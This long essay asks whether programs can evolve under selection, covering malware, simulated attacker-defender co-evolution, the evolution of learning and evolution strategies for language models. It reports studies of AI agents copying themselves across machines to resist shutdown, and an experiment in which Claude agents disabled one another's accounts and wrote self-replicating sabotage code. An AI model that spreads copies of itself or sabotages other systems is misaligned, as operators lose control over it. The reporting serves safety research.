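### Changes in appearance and changes in function

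Malware became more sophisticated over the next fourteen years, but in 2008 Dimitris Iliopoulos, Péter Ször and Christoph Adami described much the same limitation in *Darwin inside the machines*. Ször worked for the antivirus company Symantec, and Adami was one of the creators of Avida. They argued that even the most elaborate self-altering viruses varied only in appearance, so a detector that recognised their behaviour would catch every variant. If the viruses in a population behaved differently from one another, some might survive.

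A defence acts as natural selection only if it removes some variants at a higher rate than others. Suppose two variants of a virus both double every day, and a defence then removes 60% of the first and 20% of the second. For every 100 copies in the morning, the first variant has 80 by evening and the second has 160, so the ratio of the second to the first doubles every day. If the second began as one copy in a thousand, it would be as common as the first in about ten days. If the defence removed half of each, the numbers of both would stay constant.

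A defence that removes no variants exerts no selection. Luo's report *Whetstones* (2026) describes this happening in a closed laboratory, where a blacklist caught none of the variants and selection began only when a stronger defence started removing them.

Iliopoulos and colleagues overstated their case, though, when they wrote that viruses will never differ in reproductive success unless they differ in function. A new appearance is enough to create a difference if scanners miss it and the virus's copies inherit it. One of the paper's own examples seems to meet both conditions.

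### Accidental variants

One variant of CIH, a Windows virus, arose when random corruption altered a non-essential part of one copy. The altered copy could still replicate, but most scanners no longer recognised it. It met Lewontin's three conditions without any programmer's help: it differed from other copies, it could pass the difference on, and the difference improved its chances of surviving. However, the corruption did not give the virus any new behaviour.

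A bug in Microsoft Word produced far more variants, thousands of them, by randomly corrupting viruses written as macros (lists of commands stored in a document). Many could probably still spread, because Word often ignored the damaged commands, much as impossible operations do nothing in Tierra.

Programs also combined by accident. A virus called Pinfi infected worms, and the pair then replicated in new environments as a single threat. Security products did not always recognise an infected worm, which helped both survive. This recalls Barricelli's view that simple replicators need to join together, although Iliopoulos and colleagues describe no combination that later became more complex.

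All of these accidents were single steps. In Avida, the line of programs that evolved EQU went through 111 changes, many of which mattered only because later changes built on them. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware would have to take in whole pieces of working code to evolve through a similar series of steps, since random changes to machine code usually break it. They cited research suggesting that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless, and expected borrowed code to be harmless much more often than random changes.

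They also expected this kind of evolution to be fast. A population of *E. coli* bacteria had taken about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they thought that computer viruses could go through a similar number within weeks. Over four weeks, that would mean a new generation every 77 seconds.

They predicted that if someone created malware that could evolve, it would develop complex new behaviour, and detectors that look for known behaviour would soon stop working. They allowed that the evolved malware might share some feature that defenders could still detect, or that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology.

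The second possibility is quite likely, because the part of a virus that steals data or destroys files usually does nothing to help it reproduce and may attract attention. A copy that lost this part would often do better. There is also no obvious pressure towards general ability. Iliopoulos and colleagues expected evolving malware to come to resemble ordinary, harmless programs, because defenders leave those alone. Such malware would succeed in much the same way as the Pong networks that survived by keeping their paddles still.

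### Where the new ideas come from

Luo writes that nobody has observed self-evolving malware succeeding widely and that people still run the most advanced intrusions. Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of some attempts to create it before 2008 but considered them failures.

But malware has kept changing. Mirai is a network of hijacked devices that attackers have used to overwhelm websites with traffic. O'Reilly and colleagues present a record of the network's size, which climbs before an attack, falls sharply as defenders respond, and climbs again as its tactics change. They compare attacks of this kind to a biological species, because attackers abandon the tactics that fail and adapt the ones that work. The number of attacks and the variety in their size barely change over time, which O'Reilly and colleagues liken to the Red Queen.

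The comparison is fair at that level of description, but people choose the tactics and write the changes, and other people work out how to respond. This is like the chess program whose author improves it every year, except that two groups of authors are working against each other. The contest is an arms race because each side's gains force the other to improve. It is good evidence that competition drives people to write better programs, but weak evidence that programs could improve in the same way without people.

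Malware writers also have a reason to stay in control of their programs. A criminal who uses a program to make money needs it to keep the code that makes the money, and natural selection would tend to discard that code.

Luo also cites recent malware that uses a language model to choose its actions. Such a program can do things its writer never specified. But the model's abilities come from its training, and the malware doesn't necessarily pass on anything the model works out while running.

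### Simulated attackers and defenders

Researchers can simulate the contest between attacks and defences so that both evolve without a programmer revising each one. O'Reilly and colleagues built RIVALS, a framework that uses genetic programming to co-evolve a population of attacks and a population of defences. The aim is to show network designers what attackers might do before they do it.

In one example algorithm, the populations of attackers and defenders take turns. The attackers reproduce with mutation and crossover, and the algorithm tests the new attacks against the current defences. The new attack with the best worst-case result replaces the worst attack in the population if it is better. The defenders then take their turn.

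For example, the score could be the share of a website's legitimate traffic that still gets through, so attackers want a low score.

| | Against defence 1 | Against defence 2 | Worst result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Attack B | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The algorithm ranks attack B above attack A, although both average 55%. Scoring attacks by their best result would put A first, which would change the kind of opponent the defenders face and so the course of the arms race.

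Populations of 100 attackers and 100 defenders need 10,000 simulated contests per generation if every attack meets every defence, but only 100 if each competitor has a single opponent. Using a single opponent gives a poorer estimate of ability, because a competitor's score depends heavily on which opponent it met. Attackers and defenders also have different moves, which can create an imbalance between the populations.

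These simulated programs do evolve, which malware in the wild has hardly done, but only within a narrow simulation. Its designer has to choose the functions that evolution can use to build an attack or a defence, the rules of the contest and the scoring. Evolution may combine the permitted moves in ways that nobody expected, which is useful for testing a defence, but it can't discover a weakness that the simulation leaves out.

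### AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. An agent that can install its own model on another machine and start it there is a replicator that can already write programs. Spafford imagined that a virus able to change its own function would have to be enormous, and such an agent fits that description well.

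The UK's AI Security Institute used a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the separate abilities an AI model would need to replicate on its own. None of the seven leading models it tested had all of these abilities yet. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, but had difficulty copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines.

Later models have gone further. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for self-replication. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says he believes a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly replied that the test environments were often "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring in a real company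 could change the outcome.

Another objection is the size of the models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that security experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. At ten megabits per second, a 500-gigabyte model would take more than four and a half days to send. One of the experts thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it needs.

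Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at whether much smaller models could spread between cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. At one byte per parameter, it would take up nine gigabytes, more than two million times the size of a 4,000-byte virus. Sending it at ten megabits per second would still take only about two hours.

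Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps of replication, but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main test. The researchers planted an AI worm on one of eight networked cloud computers, set up to resemble Android devices, and instructed it to spread to the others. Of the freely downloadable models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

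In a separate experiment, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 television boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. The model ran, but slowly. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying models might follow soon after. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic advised people to make systems harder to infect, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

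Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was unconvinced. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons to doubt that the same agents would do as well against real devices, or would try to spread without being asked. They cast less doubt on the narrower finding that a model can carry out the steps of copying itself in an easy environment.

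The two sides have similar views of the present. The critics think the most capable models are too large to spread easily, and Zhou and Freeman found that the small ones are not yet capable enough. They disagree mainly about how long these limits will last.

### Conflict between agents

Agents can also fight one another, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same server program, but each had instructions to use a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model they tested.

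With every model, the agents soon treated the others' work as deliberate interference. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' software. Some of the sabotage was self-replicating malware. In some runs, one agent won by locking the others out. In others, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed the hostile code and asked a human to intervene.

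The outcome depended strongly on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some came only after one agent had forced the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or reached no settlement.

For a few hours, this was an arms race, with each attack leading to a countermeasure and then a stronger attack. It wasn't evolution, because the agents could already do these things and winning did not make any type of agent more common. All three were copies of the same model, and the winner of one run did not supply the agents for the next.

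### What the copies inherit

Self-copying agents can adapt to unfamiliar machines, but a population of them evolves only if copies differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many further copies they make. The most obvious thing to pass on is the model itself, but its weights are normally copied exactly, which introduces no variation. Zhou and Freeman also mention that a worm might download a published model each time it copies itself instead of carrying its own, in which case even a useful change to the weights would be lost after one generation.

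Copies of one model also tend to act alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 independently gave their first code branch the same name. In another experiment, each agent could create anything impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because their instructions and histories will differ, but those differences matter for evolution only if the agents pass them on.

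Written notes are more promising. Nolan reports that the first generation of small models set up a working copy 45% of the time, and that later generations, which could read their predecessors' notes, succeeded up to 84% of the time. These later copies did inherit something new, much as in Lo and Zhao's second case, where individuals pass on what they have learned.

An improvement of this size could determine whether a population of agents dies out or spreads. Suppose each agent tries to copy itself twice before someone removes it, and setting up the copy is the only step that can fail. At a 45% success rate, each agent leaves 0.9 copies on average, and 100 agents dwindle to about 35 after ten generations. At 84%, each leaves 1.68, and the 100 grow to about 18,000.

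But the experiment, as Nolan describes it, compared earlier generations with later ones and did not set rival lines of agents against each other. Later copies may have done better simply because they had more advice to read, and every line could improve that way without displacing another. To test for selection, researchers could give several lines the same starting model, let each write its own notes, and have them compete for the same machines. If lines with better notes took over and their descendants improved the notes further, that would be evolution by natural selection, acting on the notes while the model stayed the same. A model can use only the advice it understands, so there is presumably a limit to how much notes could achieve.

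The tests so far have been too small to show much evolution. A worm that starts on one machine needs only seven successful copies to fill a network of eight.

A larger outbreak would provide more copies but not necessarily many generations. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of a few days, one device could lead to a million in two months, after only 20 doublings. If each generation also lasted three days, the 31,500 generations that Iliopoulos and colleagues thought possible within weeks would take about 259 years. A large population can try many variants at once, which makes up for some of the delay, but changes that build on one another still have to arise in order. The notes improved within a few generations, so rapid adaptation in such a population would probably come more from what the agents learned and wrote down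 than from selection.

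## Whether selection produces programs that learn

The agents that left notes for their successors could already learn, because people had trained the models inside them. The fourth premise is that even if programs start without this ability, selection for surviving and copying will eventually favour programs that change their behaviour in response to experience.

### When learning pays

Learning helps only if the right behaviour changes too quickly for inherited behaviour to keep up, yet stays the same long enough for a program to use what it learns. The program also needs some signal during its lifetime that indicates which behaviour is right.

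Suppose a program lives for 100 steps, and one of two actions earns a point at every step. A learner spends ten steps trying both, earning about five points, and then chooses correctly for the other 90. If copying its extra code takes time equivalent to ten points, it ends up with 85. A program that always repeats an inherited action scores either 100 or nothing, so the learner does better on average if the inherited action is right less than 85% of the time. But if the program lives for only 20 steps, the learner finishes with five points, while a fixed action chosen at random averages ten. And if the right action changes randomly at every step, the learner has nothing to learn and still loses ten points to copying its extra code.

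Simulations show the same effect of lifespan. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, organisms that lived for 500 time steps could learn efficiently within 20 steps. With a lifespan of 50 steps, learning evolved less often, especially where the environment changed slowly or only a little.

An arms race may not provide such conditions, even though the opponents keep changing. Opponents that change by mutation do so over generations, so a program that copies itself quickly may keep up by mutation too, without learning. Zaman's Avida hosts escaped their parasites this way, by switching to a different function. A program also has to survive an attack to learn from it, so a virus can't learn from a scanner that deletes it. Opponents may also benefit from being unpredictable, which would leave less to learn.

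Selection probably favors learning most in long-lived programs that meet many opponents and survive most of the encounters. If some opponents can already learn, they may change within a single lifetime, faster than selection can follow. That could explain why learning improves once it exists, but not how it begins.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning might also help evolution. In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and two other researchers independently proposed that what animals learn could influence the evolution of their inherited traits, even though parents do not pass on learned behaviour through their genes. This became known as the Baldwin effect.

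In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated the effect with a deliberately extreme model. An organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a nearly correct one is no better than any other incorrect one. Selection therefore can't favor any individual until one happens to have all 20 correct. In a random population of 1,000, the expected number of such individuals is about 0.001.

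Hinton and Nowlan then allowed each gene to be 1 (correct), 0 (incorrect) or ?, which left the connection open for learning to set. Each individual had 1,000 trials. In each trial it set all its open connections at random, and it stopped if it found the correct combination. Its offspring inherited its genes, including every ?, but not the settings it had found.

At the start, half the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. An individual with even one 0 can never succeed, but 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of individuals have none, which is about three in a population of 1,000. These individuals have 13 open connections on average, which gives more than 8,000 combinations, and roughly one in six of the individuals should find the right combination within 1,000 trials. The expected number of successful individuals in the first generation is therefore about 0.56, nearly 600 times as many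 as without learning.

An individual that succeeded on trial g had fitness

1 + 19(1,000 − g)/1,000

so success after 400 trials gave a fitness of 12.4, while an individual that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. Individuals with more correct genes tended to succeed sooner and leave more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

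In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) reports that the 0s disappear by about generation 20, leaving roughly 55% 1s and 45% ?s. Hinton and Nowlan explained the remaining ?s by saying that individuals could learn the last few settings so quickly that inheriting them brought little benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, because an individual with nine open connections needs 512 trials on average, and having one fewer would raise its expected fitness by about 30%. A more likely reason is that the 1s died out at some positions before selection could spread them, and the model has no mutation to bring them back.

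### What the critics found

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argued that even if a correct individual appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument was wrong. In the model, a child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. If the first parent is correct and the second is random, the child is also correct about one time in 19. A correct individual's fitness of 20 gives it about 20 matings as first parent, so it leaves slightly more than one correct child on average. Including its matings as second parent, it leaves about two.

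In simulations without learning, the correct combination took over a population of 1,000 in 17% of runs, after an average of 174 generations. With about 10,000 individuals, it took over in at least 99% of runs. Learning made a large difference in the smaller population, but the problem could be solved without it.

The result also depended on the numbers of connections and trials. Ten open connections have 1,024 combinations, about as many as the 1,000 trials each individual had. Santos and colleagues calculated that with 30 connections and the same number of trials, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

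Learning also took many attempts in this model. A thousand learners with 1,000 trials each made up to a million attempts per generation, while 100,000 individuals without learning solved the problem about as quickly with a tenth as many. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that a trial takes an animal far fewer resources than producing a new organism. Their argument is good for animals but weaker for small programs, which may take no longer to copy than to test.

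Cooperation can also make partial solutions useful. Houghton used it in place of learning, putting individuals in groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 positions, at least one member had the correct gene. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 and then more slowly towards 20.

Learning can also slow evolution down. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, worked out when this happens in a population that is climbing towards higher fitness. For each genotype x, they divided its fitness with learning by its fitness without it:

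g(x) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning

Learning speeds up evolution if g is larger for genotypes that were already better, and slows it down if g is smaller for them. Suppose two types have fitness 1 and 2, and learning raises these to 3 and 4. The better type's advantage shrinks from 100% to 33%, so it spreads more slowly. If learning had raised only the better type, from 2 to 4, its advantage would have grown to 300%.

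*The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) reports both effects in fruit flies. The researchers bred flies only from eggs laid on one of two fruits. In some populations, the flies could first learn to avoid the other fruit from its bitter taste. Paenke and colleagues give the inborn preference for the chosen fruit at the start and after 23 generations.

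| Chosen fruit | At the start | Evolved without learning | Evolved with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning helped when the flies began with a weak preference for the chosen fruit and was a hindrance when they began with a strong one. Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning makes the most difference to flies with an intermediate preference, though other explanations are possible.

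The Baldwin effect gives only limited support to the premise that selection produces programs that learn. Hinton and Nowlan built the ability to learn into their model, and selection then reduced how much each individual had to learn. Another early paper, *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, objected that the model used random search rather than learning as such. Hinton and Nowlan also assumed that an organism could recognise the correct combination when it found it, and noted that this ability would have to exist first.

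### Learning that evolved in Avida

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, started with Avida programs that could reproduce but could not learn, sense or move. Each program lived alone on a grid with a winding trail of nutrients. One number marked the straight parts of the trail and another marked empty ground. Two more numbers marked left and right turns, but the simulator chose these at random for each program's lifetime, so a program could not inherit their meaning and had to find out which was which. The further a program followed the trail without straying, the faster its offspring ran.

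Most programs that completed the trail did so without learning. They always turned the same way first at a bend, and if this took them off the trail, they stepped back and turned the other way. This strategy, which Pontes and colleagues call error recovery, scored about 80% of the maximum. The best learners went the wrong way once, remembered the number they had misread and made no further mistakes, scoring 97% to 99%.

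Learning could appear suddenly. In one line of programs, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98% by making the program store the number at a bend after recovering from an error. As with EQU, the final step was small only because of earlier ones. The program already had a routine for recovering from errors and code for storing a number, though the storage code had been useless until then.

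Learning was rare, evolving in about 7% of populations in the first experiment. In the second, the two turn signals swapped meanings near the end of the trail, and only 18 of 900 populations evolved programs that could learn the new meanings. Pontes and colleagues think that error recovery worked so well that learning often added too little benefit, particularly if the extra code slowed reproduction. Cutting the available memory from 26 numbers to two made no significant difference, so a shortage of memory was not the obstacle.

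Learning evolved only where the trail began with a pattern that stayed the same across generations, which let programs evolve fixed responses first. In the 50 populations where the directions of the first turns were unpredictable from the start, no program got past the first turn. An environment that changes enough to reward learning may therefore change too much for learning to begin evolving.

The researchers supplied the instructions for sensing, turning and stepping, and a single instruction that performed reproduction. They also designed the trails and the scoring. But they did not write the learning procedure or specify that empty ground was a sign of a mistake. The programs evolved the sort of recognition that Hinton and Nowlan had to assume. This is the clearest evidence that selection can produce learning where there was none, though the programs learned only the meaning of one or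 two numbers.

Selection also removed flexibility that the programs didn't need. Where the signals never swapped, some lines that could relearn them had descendants that could learn them only once. The programs didn't interact, so the experiment doesn't test whether an arms race would favour learning.

### Evolved learning rules

Other researchers have started with a system that can store what it learns and evolved the rule it uses to learn. In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), David Chalmers evolved rules for training very simple neural networks. Each rule used a weight's current value, the input, the output and the correct answer to calculate how much to change the weight. Chalmers scored the rules by how well networks trained with them learned a set of small classification tasks. Evolution produced the delta rule, a known rule that changes each weight in proportion to the input multiplied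 by the error. For networks this simple, the delta rule is a form of gradient descent.

Chalmers had chosen the four quantities and the ways a rule could combine them, so evolution mainly had to find the right coefficients. More encouragingly, rules evolved on a greater variety of tasks did better on new ones, which suggests that selection can favour fairly general learning provided the environment is varied enough.

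Basic learning may not need a complex mechanism. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, evolved small neural networks that learned which food smells went with edible food. McGregor, Vasas and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks*, evolved simulated chemical systems that could learn an association. The simplest of these systems had only one core reaction. These results make it more plausible that learning could arise by chance, but they also mean that the emergence of learning is little evidence of how far it will develop.

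AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google published in 2020, gave evolution much more freedom. It started with empty programs and evolved whole machine-learning programs out of basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. Each program's score was its accuracy on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of image apart. Evolution produced linear models, and later two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. It also produced some refinements that people already used, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training.

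These learners were far more capable than the ones in Avida, but the researchers had also built more into the system. It ran the learning part of each program after every example and supplied the correct answer, so programs did not have to evolve the ability to recognize that there was something to learn. Programs also did not have to copy themselves, and they survived according to a fixed score. AutoML-Zero is good evidence that a blind search for a learning algorithm can find gradient descent, but it leaves open whether gradient descent would evolve among programs that merely compete to survive.

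Most later work has moved further from producing learning by selection alone. In 2023, Google researchers evolved Lion, a method for adjusting the weights of large neural networks, but they started from an existing method and simplified the result by hand. In 2025, Google DeepMind used mainly gradient descent, rather than selection, to find a rule for learning by trial and error that outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games. Systems like AlphaEvolve start with a language model, which is already a capable learner.

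### Selection for survival alone

Selection for survival alone can produce considerable skill even in programs that do not learn, such as the networks of Schmidgall and Hays. In the tank game BattleZone, where a program had to destroy enemy vehicles to avoid starving, the evolved network destroyed a median of 102 over its five lives, comparable to many of the best results from systems trained to maximise the score. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a series of targets to gain energy. It spun rapidly while folding and extending, sweeping through every possible position instead of aiming at the targets. When the researchers made movement use energy, the arm switched to slow, precise reaching.

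Fixed behaviour was enough in these worlds because the rules stayed the same from one generation to the next.

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) made learning a condition of reproduction. Each program had to train a neural network to write out the program's own code, and could reproduce only when the network succeeded. It then launched two copies with slightly different settings, such as network size and how far each training step moved the weights. There was room for only 16 programs at a time, so those that trained quickly had an advantage. The average training time fell from 175 to 41 seconds over 500 programs.

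Selection clearly improved the learning here, even without a score for learning speed. But Schmidgall had written the gradient-descent procedure, and mutation could change only a few numbers in it. The advantage of learning was also artificial, since a computer can copy a file in a fraction of a second. If a mutation had let a program copy its code directly, that program would have multiplied much faster than the others, and learning would probably have disappeared.

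### Brains as a precedent

Animal brains are the strongest evidence that natural selection can produce capable learners. Nobody scored animals for intelligence, yet the ability to learn that evolved in them eventually became general enough for people to do mathematics, which could hardly have helped their distant ancestors survive.

Experiments on fruit flies suggest that selection on one task can improve learning on others. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes flies that researchers bred for their ability to remember which of two fruits had tasted bitter. Within about two dozen generations, the flies learned faster and remembered for longer. They also became better at linking smells with a mechanical shock, although the researchers had not selected for that. The flies could already learn when the experiment began, so it doesn't show how learning originates.

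It also raises the question of why wild flies had not already become better learners when they had the genetic variation to do so. Kawecki suggests that the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. The improved flies had shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well. Large brains also use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and up to half in infants.

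Most lineages never evolved large brains. Bacteria, plants and fungi have flourished without brains, and most animals have small ones. We also can't tell from our own existence how likely human-level learning was, because only a species that had evolved it would be asking the question. So although brains show that selection can produce general learning, they give little reason to expect it in any particular population.

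For software, much of the disadvantage of being able to learn would come from slower copying, since even a small language model takes far longer to send than a simple virus. A program that carried such a model would have to survive much better than its simpler rivals, or reach machines they could not, to make up for the delay.

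## Gradient descent compared with selection

The most capable learning programs today are large language models, and competition between programs contributed little to their abilities. Developers train them in two main stages. In pre-training, gradient descent adjusts the model to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely.

### What varies and what carries over

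During pre-training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.3, and 50% gives 0.7. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats on more text.

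The training text varies from step to step, but there is only one set of weights, which each step inherits in full from the step before, so there is no rival set for selection to remove. Developers do use artificial selection when they compare trial runs and keep the settings that work best, but it acts on only a few choices, such as the size of the network. The text also contains a great deal of what people already know, whereas a population of programs competing only to survive has nothing comparable to learn from.

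Reinforcement learning is more like selection. The model writes several answers to a question, and a person, a program or another model scores them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) names PPO and GRPO as the two main methods for language models. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

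Suppose answer i has probability pᵢ and score rᵢ, and the average score is r̄. In an idealised version of this training, which can adjust the probability of each answer separately,

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with answers in place of programs. If the correct answer scores 1 and all others score 0, a correct answer that the model gives 10% of the time gains probability at a rate of 0.09 per unit of time. At 0.1%, the rate is only 0.001, and an answer that the model never gives cannot gain probability.

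The answers don't copy themselves, though. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights to favour the better answers, and the next step starts from those weights. Because the same weights produce all the model's answers, learning to solve one problem can improve its solutions to others. In the replicator equation, one type gains no skill from another's success. People also choose the questions and the scoring, so any selection here is artificial.

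### How much information selection provides

If a breeder tests n random variants of a program and keeps the best, the choice is among n possibilities, so it provides at most log₂(n) bits of information. That is about 10 bits for 1,000 variants and 20 for a million. Each additional bit requires twice as many tests. Turing saw the same problem with teaching a machine only by reward and punishment.

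A full ranking of n variants provides up to log₂(n!) bits of information. For 30 variants this is about 108 bits, compared with 4.9 for choosing only the best one.

A gradient contains a number for every weight. In a model with a billion weights, recording only whether each weight should go up or down takes a billion bits. Much of this information may be useless, because a gradient based on a small sample of text is noisy and many weights hardly matter. But computing the gradient takes only about three times as much work as running the model once on the same text, while testing 1,000 variants means running it 1,000 times.

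Selection can make up some of the difference by running for many generations. If it kept the best of 1,000 variants in each generation, a line of programs could accumulate up to ten million bits of information over a million generations.

### Estimating a gradient from random changes

Evolution strategies combine random variation with something close to gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a version used to train neural networks. The program makes copies of a network, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network's weights towards the changes that scored well.

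If θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, σ sets the size of the changes and F is the score, the estimated gradient is

(1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where the sum runs over all n copies. The program multiplies this estimate by a step size and adds it to θ.

The simple network described earlier had one weight, w = 1, an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. If its score is minus the squared error, raising w by 0.1 gives a score of −14.44, and lowering it by 0.1 gives −17.64. With ε equal to 1 and −1, n = 2 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives (−14.44 + 17.64)/0.2 = 16, which is exactly the slope of the score at w = 1. Salimans and colleagues tested their changes in opposite pairs like this one.

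With many weights, each random change reveals the slope in only one direction. Suppose the score changes in a straight line over short distances, and the true gradient g has length 1. Subtracting the original network's score, which doesn't change the estimate on average, turns the formula into

(1/n) Σ (g·εᵢ) εᵢ

where g·εᵢ measures how far the random change points along the gradient. In the direction of g, the estimate is an average of n squared standard normal numbers, which is about 1. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it is an average of n random products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its variance is 1/n. The squared length of all this sideways movement is therefore about (d − 1)/n, and the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

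cos² ≈ 1 / (1 + (d − 1)/n) ≈ n/d

when d is much larger than n. For a billion weights and 1,000 random directions, it is one in a million. The cosine is one in a thousand, and the angle is 89.94 degrees, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient.

Keeping only the best variant is even worse. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is typically about 3.2, so the best change has a squared cosine of about 10/d, roughly a hundredth of what combining all 1,000 changes gives.

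According to *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026), the number of random directions must grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the estimate equally accurate. Testing each direction also takes longer in a larger model, so the computation per update grows with the square of the model's size.

### Fine-tuning with small populations

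Qiu and colleagues successfully used evolution strategies on large language models with a population of only 30, although these figures make that seem unlikely to work. They adjusted every weight in pre-trained models of up to eight billion weights. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The GRPO results are for groups of 30 answers.

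| Model and number of weights | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
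| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used one set of settings for evolution strategies throughout, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour evolution strategies. The smallest model's results also fit the replicator equation. That model almost never gave a correct answer, so there was little for reinforcement learning to reinforce, whereas the weight changes in evolution strategies could produce a model that behaved differently.

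The researchers also tried rewarding a model only for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense unless the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. Training with evolution strategies did not cause this, even without a penalty.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made much larger populations practical. Its method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a table of weights from two much smaller tables, so a processor can test many variants at once. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. A 14-billion-weight model improved from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 processors. Both models used RWKV, a recurrent design that suits the method because it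 leaves more memory for variants. On Qwen models, the results were similar to GRPO's, so the advantage on Countdown may not be typical.

Scoring whole models is useful when a reward depends on more than one answer. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies because the reward compared a model's answer with its separate statement about whether it knew the answer.

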